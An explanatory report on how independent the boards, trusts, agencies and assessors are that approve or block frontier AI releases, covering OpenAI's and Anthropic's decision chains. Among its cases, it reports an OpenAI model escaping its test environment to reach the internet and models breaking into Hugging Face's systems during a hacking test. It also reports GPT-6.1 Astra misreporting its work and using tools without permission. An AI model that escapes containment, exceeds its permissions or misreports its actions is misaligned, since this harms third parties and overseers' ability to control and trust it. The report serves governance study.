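# Independence of Oversight Bodies in Approving or Blocking Risky AI Model Releases

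## Release decisions and the bodies that make them

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own safety standard, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That June, a US government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

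Both were decisions about release, which means making an AI model available outside the company that trained it (the developer), either to selected customers or to everyone. Release decisions carry the most risk with frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, because a model that can help a bank find security flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

An oversight body is any board, committee, agency or assessor that reviews release decisions that others make or propose. Some of these bodies can only advise, while others hold a veto, which means nobody else in the same organisation can lawfully go ahead with a release the body has rejected.

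### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment, or release, often happens in two steps, first to a few customers and later to the public.

During research and training, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits its contact with other systems, and decide whether the training run may continue. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated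 use. Eight days before the proposal, one of OpenAI's models in training had exploited a fault in network settings to reach the internet, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model, often before any release. ITHome reported that OpenAI employees can connect a model at this stage to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. The model can do damage before any customer has it, so an oversight body that first reviews it shortly before launch has missed a risky period.

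How early a review has to start depends on the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, as the company's first Critical model because of its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

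A reviewer has more choices than yes and no:

- Approve. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may clear a model for further development, internal use and release if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It must write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions the reasoning would stop holding.
- Approve with conditions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model, as The Indian Express explained in *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.
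- Limit the release to chosen customers. Anthropic kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to a few organisations. OpenAI planned to start Astra with a limited group too, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.
- Delay, usually to get more tests or better safeguards.
- Refuse. In practice this can look much like a delay. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* a model with too much remaining risk stays unreleased "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented", so the developer can always come back with a safer version.
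- Withdraw a model that is already out. By then customers depend on it, and the costs fall on them as well as on the developer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, withdrawal no longer works, because copies remain in other hands.

Developers also make release decisions after a model's first launch. The *Preparedness Framework* can require a new review when OpenAI changes how an existing model is made available, for instance by letting customers retrain it or by publishing its weights. An oversight body whose mandate covers only the first launch would not review these changes.

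### The kinds of oversight body

Five kinds of body take part in release decisions. They differ in their powers and, just as much, in whom they can displease without suffering consequences.

| Kind of body | Who creates it | Advice or veto | Whom it can disappoint only at a cost to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The developer's executives | Usually advice | The chief executive, who controls its members' posts, and colleagues waiting to launch |
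| Board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The developer's board of directors | A veto if the board grants one | Fellow directors, investors, and the executives who supply its information |
| Trust or foundation above the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The developer's founders or owners, in its corporate documents | Mostly indirect power, through the choice of directors; a veto only where the rules provide one | Those who can amend its powers, and investors |
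| Government agency, such as the US Department of Commerce | The legislature or the head of government | A veto where the law gives one; otherwise requests | Ministers or the president, the legislature that votes its budget, the party in power |
| Outside assessor, such as METR or Apollo Research | Its own founders; the developer admits it by agreement | Advice, sometimes public | The developer that grants access and may pay, and other developers who might hire it |

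The management group works most closely with the evidence. At OpenAI, it reads one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse it. The group's members therefore depend on the person whose plan they review for both their influence and their jobs.

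A board committee is further removed from the launch team but has less information. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the Safety and Security Committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. Company leadership briefs the committee on the test results, although the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

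Anthropic's trust was meant to escape this dependence in a different way. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a text from the time of the trust's launch, reproduces the original plan, in which five trustees with no financial interest in the company would elect a majority of its board within four years. Choosing board members gives the trust only slow, indirect influence over release decisions, but it has since gained some more direct powers. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised it to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the trust must also approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models have already created. This gives the trust something close to a veto in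 that one situation. However, the rule is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary and of which it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

A government agency can compel a developer to comply if some law covers the case. The law need not concern AI safety. Dasgupta (2026) notes in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* that the Department of Commerce acted against Anthropic under the Export Administration Regulations. An agency also does not always need a formal order. CNA reported in June 2026 that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and confined it to a small group of vetted partners because the US government asked it to. If a company expects to need the government's goodwill, the government can obtain more from it than legal powers alone would suggest.

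Outside assessors are organisations separate from both developer and government that test models or audit safeguards. Some now have staff working inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of employees. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. They can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

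The assessors' influence comes mainly from what they publish. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information from a report, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Whether the assessors' access comes close to an employee's is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow remits and cannot read internal Slack. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

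In 2023 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's plans to deploy a model above a certain capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. A board member from one company can oppose the other company's launch without opposing their own employer, but the two companies may share an interest in releasing the model.

### Independence on paper and in practice

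An oversight body's formal independence is set out in the rules on its appointment, removal, pay and authority, so anyone with the documents can check it. A body is independent in practice if it decides by the evidence on risk even when the developer, government or party it depends on wants another result. This can be observed only under such pressure, so a committee's approval of a harmless model that everyone wants to launch does not show whether the committee is independent in practice.

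Larkmoor, a hypothetical developer, wants to launch a model on 1 March, two weeks before a competitor. Its safety framework allows release only if testers get past the safeguards in at most 10 of 200 attempts, but they succeed in 31.

Two bodies review the launch. One is a board committee of five outside directors, who have fixed terms, fees that do not depend on the share price, and a veto written into the company's charter. Management sends them a short summary that mentions "isolated bypasses". Three of the five hope to join other technology boards, and a reputation for obstruction would hurt their chances. Nobody asks for the raw results, and the committee approves the launch.

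The other body is a group of six employees. The chief executive picked them, can dismiss them at will and does not have to obey them. When they write that the model failed the test, he asks them to soften the sentence, and they decline. He does not want to overrule a written warning that staff can read, so he postpones the launch for five weeks while engineers repair the safeguards.

The committee is formally independent but not independent in practice, and the reverse is true of the employees. A body is a real check if its review changes some release decisions because of risk. The employees were a real check in this sense. If the chief executive had ignored them, they would have been just as independent but not a real check. A body that blocked Larkmoor's launch to help the competitor would not be a real check either, because it would not have acted because of risk.

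The formal rules still matter. The chief executive can replace all six employees before the next launch, but the committee's terms and veto will remain if better-informed or less ambitious directors take the seats. Although rules cannot make members look at the evidence, they make it easier for members to act on it.

### Loyalty and honest disagreement

Loyalty here means that a body decides a question based on the interests of someone it depends on when it should decide based on the evidence on risk.

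Reviewers who are loyal to the developer usually approve too many releases. Their loyalty can come from salaries and shares, or from a sincere belief that their company is more careful than its competitors and should stay ahead of them.

An agency loyal to the government might approve a model because the army wants to use it, or block one because its maker has quarrelled with a ministry. Its officials will serve the next government just as readily, whichever party forms it. Loyalty to a party is narrower, since it leads officials to favour the party's allies and donors and perhaps to work against a government of the other side. An election can therefore expose party loyalty, while loyalty to government remains hard to see.

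Independent reviewers still disagree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and two careful people can judge the same test results differently. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that possibility, where another reviewer might want positive evidence of danger first. Reviewers can also disagree about the baseline for measuring added risk. If a competitor already sells a comparable model, one reviewer may think a release adds little risk, while another may see it as a second dangerous product.

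People in the AI industry disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. CBS News reported a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", alongside the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called talk of extinction "doomsday narratives". Nvidia sells the chips that run advanced AI, so Huang's stated opinion fits his commercial interest, but we can't tell from his statement alone whether that interest led him to the opinion.

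A single approval is weak evidence of whether an oversight body is independent of the developer. To use invented figures, an independent body might approve 80 of every 100 models submitted to it, since most are acceptable, while a body loyal to the developer might approve 95. An observer who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees one approval, should raise the probability of loyalty from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. A refusal is stronger evidence, and would lower the probability from 50 per cent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. But it is evidence only against loyalty to the developer, because a body loyal to a government or a party might also have refused, for its own reasons.

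The June order against Anthropic followed a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of its models, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic understood that the order also followed news of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An observer cannot tell from the order whether officials wanted to punish the company or were honestly alarmed by the news, since either motive could have led to it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for a clear process that treats the whole industry consistently. Such a process would at least let an observer compare how the same officials handled a similar model from a company that had no dispute with them.

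## Establishing who inside a company can stop a release

To find out whether a safety board can block a launch, someone has to follow one planned release through the company's documents. Different people wrote these documents at different times, and different people can change them. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Who recommends? This person or group sees the test results and writes the advice.
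- Who decides? Look for a job title. "Leadership" isn't an answer until some document defines it.
- Who can overrule the decision, and who has to tell them about it?
- Who can rewrite the rule? If the person who decides can also amend the rule, it binds that person only until the next amendment.
- What happens if nobody asks the body?

The answer to the last question depends on whether a release needs the body's consent or the body can only halt it. People call both powers a veto. Suppose Larkmoor's board committee meets on the first Monday of each month, and the launch team wants to release a model on the 20th. If the release needs the committee's consent, the team must call an extra meeting or wait. If the committee can only halt a release, the team can launch on the 20th, and the members may first hear of it two weeks later, when customers are already using the model.

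### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's rules come mainly from two sources, which don't match. One is the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company wrote for itself. The other is a set of commitments it made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In return, they agreed not to object when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

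Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, and OpenAI said explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse them. This arrangement predates the current framework. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (December 2023) already described leadership making decisions based on the group's reports and the board holding a veto.

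The undertakings give the committee much more power. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows it to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI's 2024 wording had left doubt about who held this power, but the memorandum names the committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power and adds that the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

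The California memorandum also promises a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because the corporation needs the committee's approval before it acts. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security action. The committee has a full veto if every frontier release counts, but if the corporation can classify a release as routine, the committee has only its power to halt, which it can't use until it finds out about the release.

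| Question | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Undertakings, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Not covered |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or designee | The corporation, with the committee's approval on safety and security |
| Who can overrule? | The board | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can rewrite the rule? | Chief executive or designee, after advice from the group | The undertakings require advance notice of changes to the committee's authority |
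| What if nobody asks? | Management can decide without the group | Depends on the unpublished contract |

In the fourth row, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same process as a recommendation about a release. Below the level of the board, the chief executive therefore makes the final decision on the rules for the chief executive's own decisions.

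The committee's powers are harder to remove. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to them, but this requirement does not oblige it to get consent. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI has no right to remove the power to halt releases, because the memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" it and neither side can end the memorandum alone. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a duty to give notice of changes makes sense only if changes are possible. The attorney general's office would have to bring the dispute to a San Francisco court for a ruling.

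Neither text explains whether the Foundation's full board could overrule its committee. This matters because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter added that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than a list of powers, but he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

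### When the advisory group has to be asked

The framework requires the advisory group to review every release that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless existing safeguards already cover the risk. The group decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases, but someone on the product side must first notice the doubt and bring the case to the group.

In its policy statement of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described the process more loosely. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. An outsider can't tell from this which decisions must go to the group and which go there only if a manager thinks it useful. OpenAI might have chosen "may" because the statement covers all three stages of a model's life,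 including many research decisions too small to send to a senior group. The statement is also a blog post and doesn't repeal the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is similarly loose. Under this framework, recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform the written justification for a release "as available and appropriate". For more detail on who decides about releases, OpenAI refers readers to its older framework.

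Employees can help detect a missing review. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, they may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. Anyone inspecting OpenAI's process could start with that recommendation, its date, the name of the person who made the final decision, and the date the committee learned of it. If the committee learned of the decision after the launch, it did not approve the release.

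### Anthropic's chain of decision

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to release a model. They had to share a decision to release, and the reports behind it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Neither body had to consent, but both would learn of the release in time to object. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the executives who applied the policy could not amend it alone.

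The 2026 policy added a requirement that both bodies consent, but only to decisions that rest partly on marginal risk. The important step in tracing a veto now comes before the vote, when somebody decides whether the argument for a release relies on marginal risk. If the executives present the model as safe enough on its own merits, the requirement doesn't apply.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Large developers rarely cancel a launch for this reason, and enough is public about the decision to apply the five questions to it.

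The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less likely to give up at an obstacle. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that it was worse in two respects. In tests, the model did not always report honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

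Jain described a trade-off between a model that stops to ask at every obstacle, which is tiresome to use, and one that never stops, which will sooner or later do something its user did not allow. According to CBS News, Jain concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

It is unclear who set the bar and who decided that the model had missed it. Jain is the only OpenAI official whose explanation appears in the main reports, and Jain spoke for the company without claiming to have made the decision. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. The framework gave the final decision to Altman or his designee. The public record contains no vote by the Safety and Security Committee or any other board committee, and no recommendation from the advisory group, though either may have happened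 in private.

It is also unclear which standard OpenAI applied. The framework's capability thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. They cover a model exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work only indirectly, because a model above a threshold also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, which can be shown by demonstrating that the model follows instructions. OpenAI may have applied this part of the framework, or it may have used a separate, unpublished product standard. If it used a separate standard, the thresholds might have allowed the launch, which is the situation for which the attorneys general secured the committee's power to halt releases.

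The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's management will hold back a model when its own safety staff find fault with it. The timing was a drawback, since the decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. But the decision also helped the company, because Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day to discuss pressure on their companies.

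The episode doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped management if it had wanted to launch. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision, but said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". He also asked for a way to determine how OpenAI had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comparison supports the decision, but carmakers also answer to safety regulators.

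The model's fate is only partly clear. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* called it an abandonment and noted that OpenAI gave no new date. Reporter.gr said the company was turning its attention to the safety of later models. By early November, OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, linked to two related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The statement of 18 November still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back. It isn't clear from the names whether either related model is a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra. A body that had refused GPT-6.1 Astra would need to know, because a developer can bring back much the same model under another name.

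### When nobody asks the body

The best-known case of a bypassed board involves OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 in the test without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

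This could happen without any intention to deceive. The engineers saw the test as a small experiment on a search engine, and the board's job was to approve deployments. But an unreleased model was answering members of the public in India. A rule that requires approval for a "deployment" should therefore state how many outside users a test can have before it counts as a deployment. The safest rule is to require approval before even a single outside user has access.

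In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff made highly consequential decisions in an area where the Safety and Security Committee had authority, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about them. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from published accounts. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming the tests on 7 July. The attack followed within days, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

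The undertakings give the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", which covers a test like this one, where no release was at stake. A body that reviews only launches would have had no reason to meet. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain doubts that it can do this well, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The group campaigned against the restructuring and tends to read gaps in the record unfavourably. OpenAI could easily answer this doubt by publishing what the committee knew on 7 July.

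A written duty to report would make such a bypass harder. It would list the events that staff must report to the committee within a fixed time, such as a model escaping its test environment. It would also require staff to suspend the tests until the committee replied, because otherwise the committee could only comment on what staff had already done.

### When the rule changes

An oversight body's veto weakens if the rule supporting it changes. Members keep their seats and powers, but they no longer have a written standard to cite when a launch worries them.

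Under OpenAI's first framework, the company scored each model's risk on four levels and could release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version instead requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its work, and that repeating the capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to find out whether the safeguards worked. These are fair technical points, but the new wording leaves more to judgement. A group that thinks a risk has not been sufficiently minimised is easier to overrule than one that can point to a score of "high".

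The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. In the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described this as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion by other means, including limits on political campaigning with its tools and investigations of misuse. It considered persuasion to fall outside its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

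The limits and investigations apply mostly after release. Manipulation has since returned as a category in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and again prefers monitoring after launch. The advisory group therefore has no firm threshold for holding back a very persuasive model. The committee could still hold one back, because its power does not depend on the thresholds.

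Not For Private Gain describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a retreat. OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks this framework, but the framework omits several promises in the older document, including the halt to development at the Critical level and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI presents the two documents as complementary, with the older one covering practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be true, in which case the advisory group's role rests mainly on the older document, which OpenAI can change more freely. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* must go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons for them within 30 days.

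#### A rule that was not ready

If a model reaches the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had no such model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. By then OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many other jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. It restarted the large run on 28 August and designated the model Critical a few days later, while the old framework was still in force.

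Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards, which included isolated test environments, encryption and extra monitoring. OpenAI could reply that it did pause and specify safeguards before continuing, as the instruction requires. But the framework contained no Critical standard to check those safeguards against. An advisory group member who thought them too weak would have had to argue from general principles, against colleagues who were writing the standard at the time.

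#### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. The reasoning is that once a dangerous model is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm.

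That reasoning is sound but limited, and requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its competitor offers little protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of 100 dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stop 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective. Only the judgement about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted the clause when it appeared, and also noted that management makes the final decisions.

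The clause does not require a vote by the Safety and Security Committee. A competitor's conduct can also influence decisions outside the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and this assessment does not require any announcement. Someone checking OpenAI's decisions should therefore also look for arguments about competitors in that assessment.

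In a related change in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The obvious objection is that a company is most tempted to release too early in a close race, which is when the pledge would have been most useful.

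Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve a decision that relies on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI requires a public announcement. Directors and trustees can refuse their approval, which must come before the release, while outsiders can object to an announcement only after management has decided. A company that wants to keep a marginal-risk clause could require both approval and an announcement, and bar amendments to the clause while a model that would benefit from them is waiting for release.

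## Appointing and removing the members of internal boards

A chief executive may be able to change a committee's members even if he cannot change its rules. Larkmoor's charter gives its five outside directors a veto, but if the chief executive nominates their successors, people he chose will hold that veto within a few years.

### What ties a member to the developer

Members tend to feel indebted to whoever appointed them, and few chief executives will appoint a person known for saying no. Outside trustees or the remaining members could make the appointments instead. Members chosen by other members do not owe their seats to the company, but boards that choose their own members tend to pick similar people, and nobody can correct the group if it drifts from its purpose.

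The power to remove members matters at least as much as the power to appoint them. The rules can allow removal only "for cause", meaning on listed grounds such as fraud or long absence, so that management can't dismiss members at will. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, stockholders can normally remove directors without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The for-cause requirement protects a director's seat on the board but not necessarily on a committee, because a board can usually change who sits on its committees by an ordinary vote. A director who objects to a launch could therefore stay on the board but lose their place on the safety committee.

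A single long term spares members the worry about reappointment that comes with short, renewable terms. Staggering the terms also slows any attempt to make the board more compliant. If six members serve six years each and one seat falls vacant every year, replacing a majority takes four years. But long terms and protection from removal also shelter idle members, so the grounds for removal should include failing to attend meetings or to read the evidence.

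Owning shares in the company gives a member a direct financial interest in approving a release. Suppose a Larkmoor director receives $250,000 a year in fees and holds $4 million in shares. If the share price falls 5 per cent on news of a postponed launch, the director loses $200,000, most of a year's fees, while a director without shares loses nothing. Other posts can create a similar interest, for example if a member also works for an investor or sits on the board whose decisions the committee reviews.

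Part-time members need their own staff, so they don't have to rely on management's summaries. They also need their own lawyer, since the company's lawyers act for the company and may be advising the executives in the same dispute.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen calculated what fraction of each board at large US companies between 1996 and 2010 had joined after the chief executive took office. As this fraction rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to performance. Directors who were independent on paper but had joined after the chief executive behaved much as if they were not independent. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how closely a board supervised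 its chief executive than the total number of independent directors.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim recorded what directors of Fortune 100 companies had in common with their chief executives from 1996 to 2005, such as a university, military service, a home region or a mutual acquaintance. By the usual test, which covers financial and family ties, 87 per cent of boards were independent. The figure fell to 62 per cent when Hwang and Kim also counted social ties. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor performance.

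Both studies compare existing companies, whose boards are not chosen at random. For example, a successful chief executive stays longer, so more of the directors will have joined after the chief executive took office. Coles and his colleagues tried to allow for this, but no statistical method removes the doubt completely.

These findings don't apply directly to a committee judging safety. The interests of the chief executive and the stockholders conflict over pay and dismissal, and the studies count a director as good for taking the stockholders' side. But the chief executive and the stockholders may both want a launch that is profitable and risky. A director with no ties to the chief executive could then serve the stockholders faithfully and still approve too many risky launches. The studies are good evidence that gratitude and friendship weaken supervision, but not that a director free of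 both will give enough weight to people outside the company.

Social ties are also harder to avoid in AI. Many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked at the same few developers and know each other. A committee that excluded all of them would have trouble understanding the evidence, so mixing them with members from aviation, medicine or nuclear safety, who have fewer friends in the AI industry, may be better.

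### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had about as much legal power as a board can have. It controlled the company, its directors had no duty to increase profits, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

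Microsoft, the main investor, had learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of over $80 billion. Venture capitalists also pressured the board, and Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

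Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also criticised the old board for acting without warning, without a full inquiry, and without letting Altman respond.

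Some people conclude from Sam Altman's firing in 2023 that OpenAI's board failed to explain itself. Most employees liked Altman, and the board gave them one vague sentence about him and nothing that might have changed their minds. The directors had details they could have shared. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board with its own lawyer and a written account of its reasons might have kept the support of some of the staff.

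Others think the board's power was never usable. Microsoft could hire the staff and supplied the computers they worked on, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI outside the board's control. The employees would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed, however good the board's reasons were. Toner and McCauley later argued along similar lines in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

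Sutskever's conduct supports the second reading. He testified in 2025 that he had compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's behaviour for the outside directors, so he knew the evidence as well as anyone. He still signed the staff letter three days after the dismissal. If the evidence did not keep him on the board's side, it probably would not have won over hundreds of employees with shares to sell. But by then he had watched the company nearly break up, and a board that had prepared its case might have prevented that.

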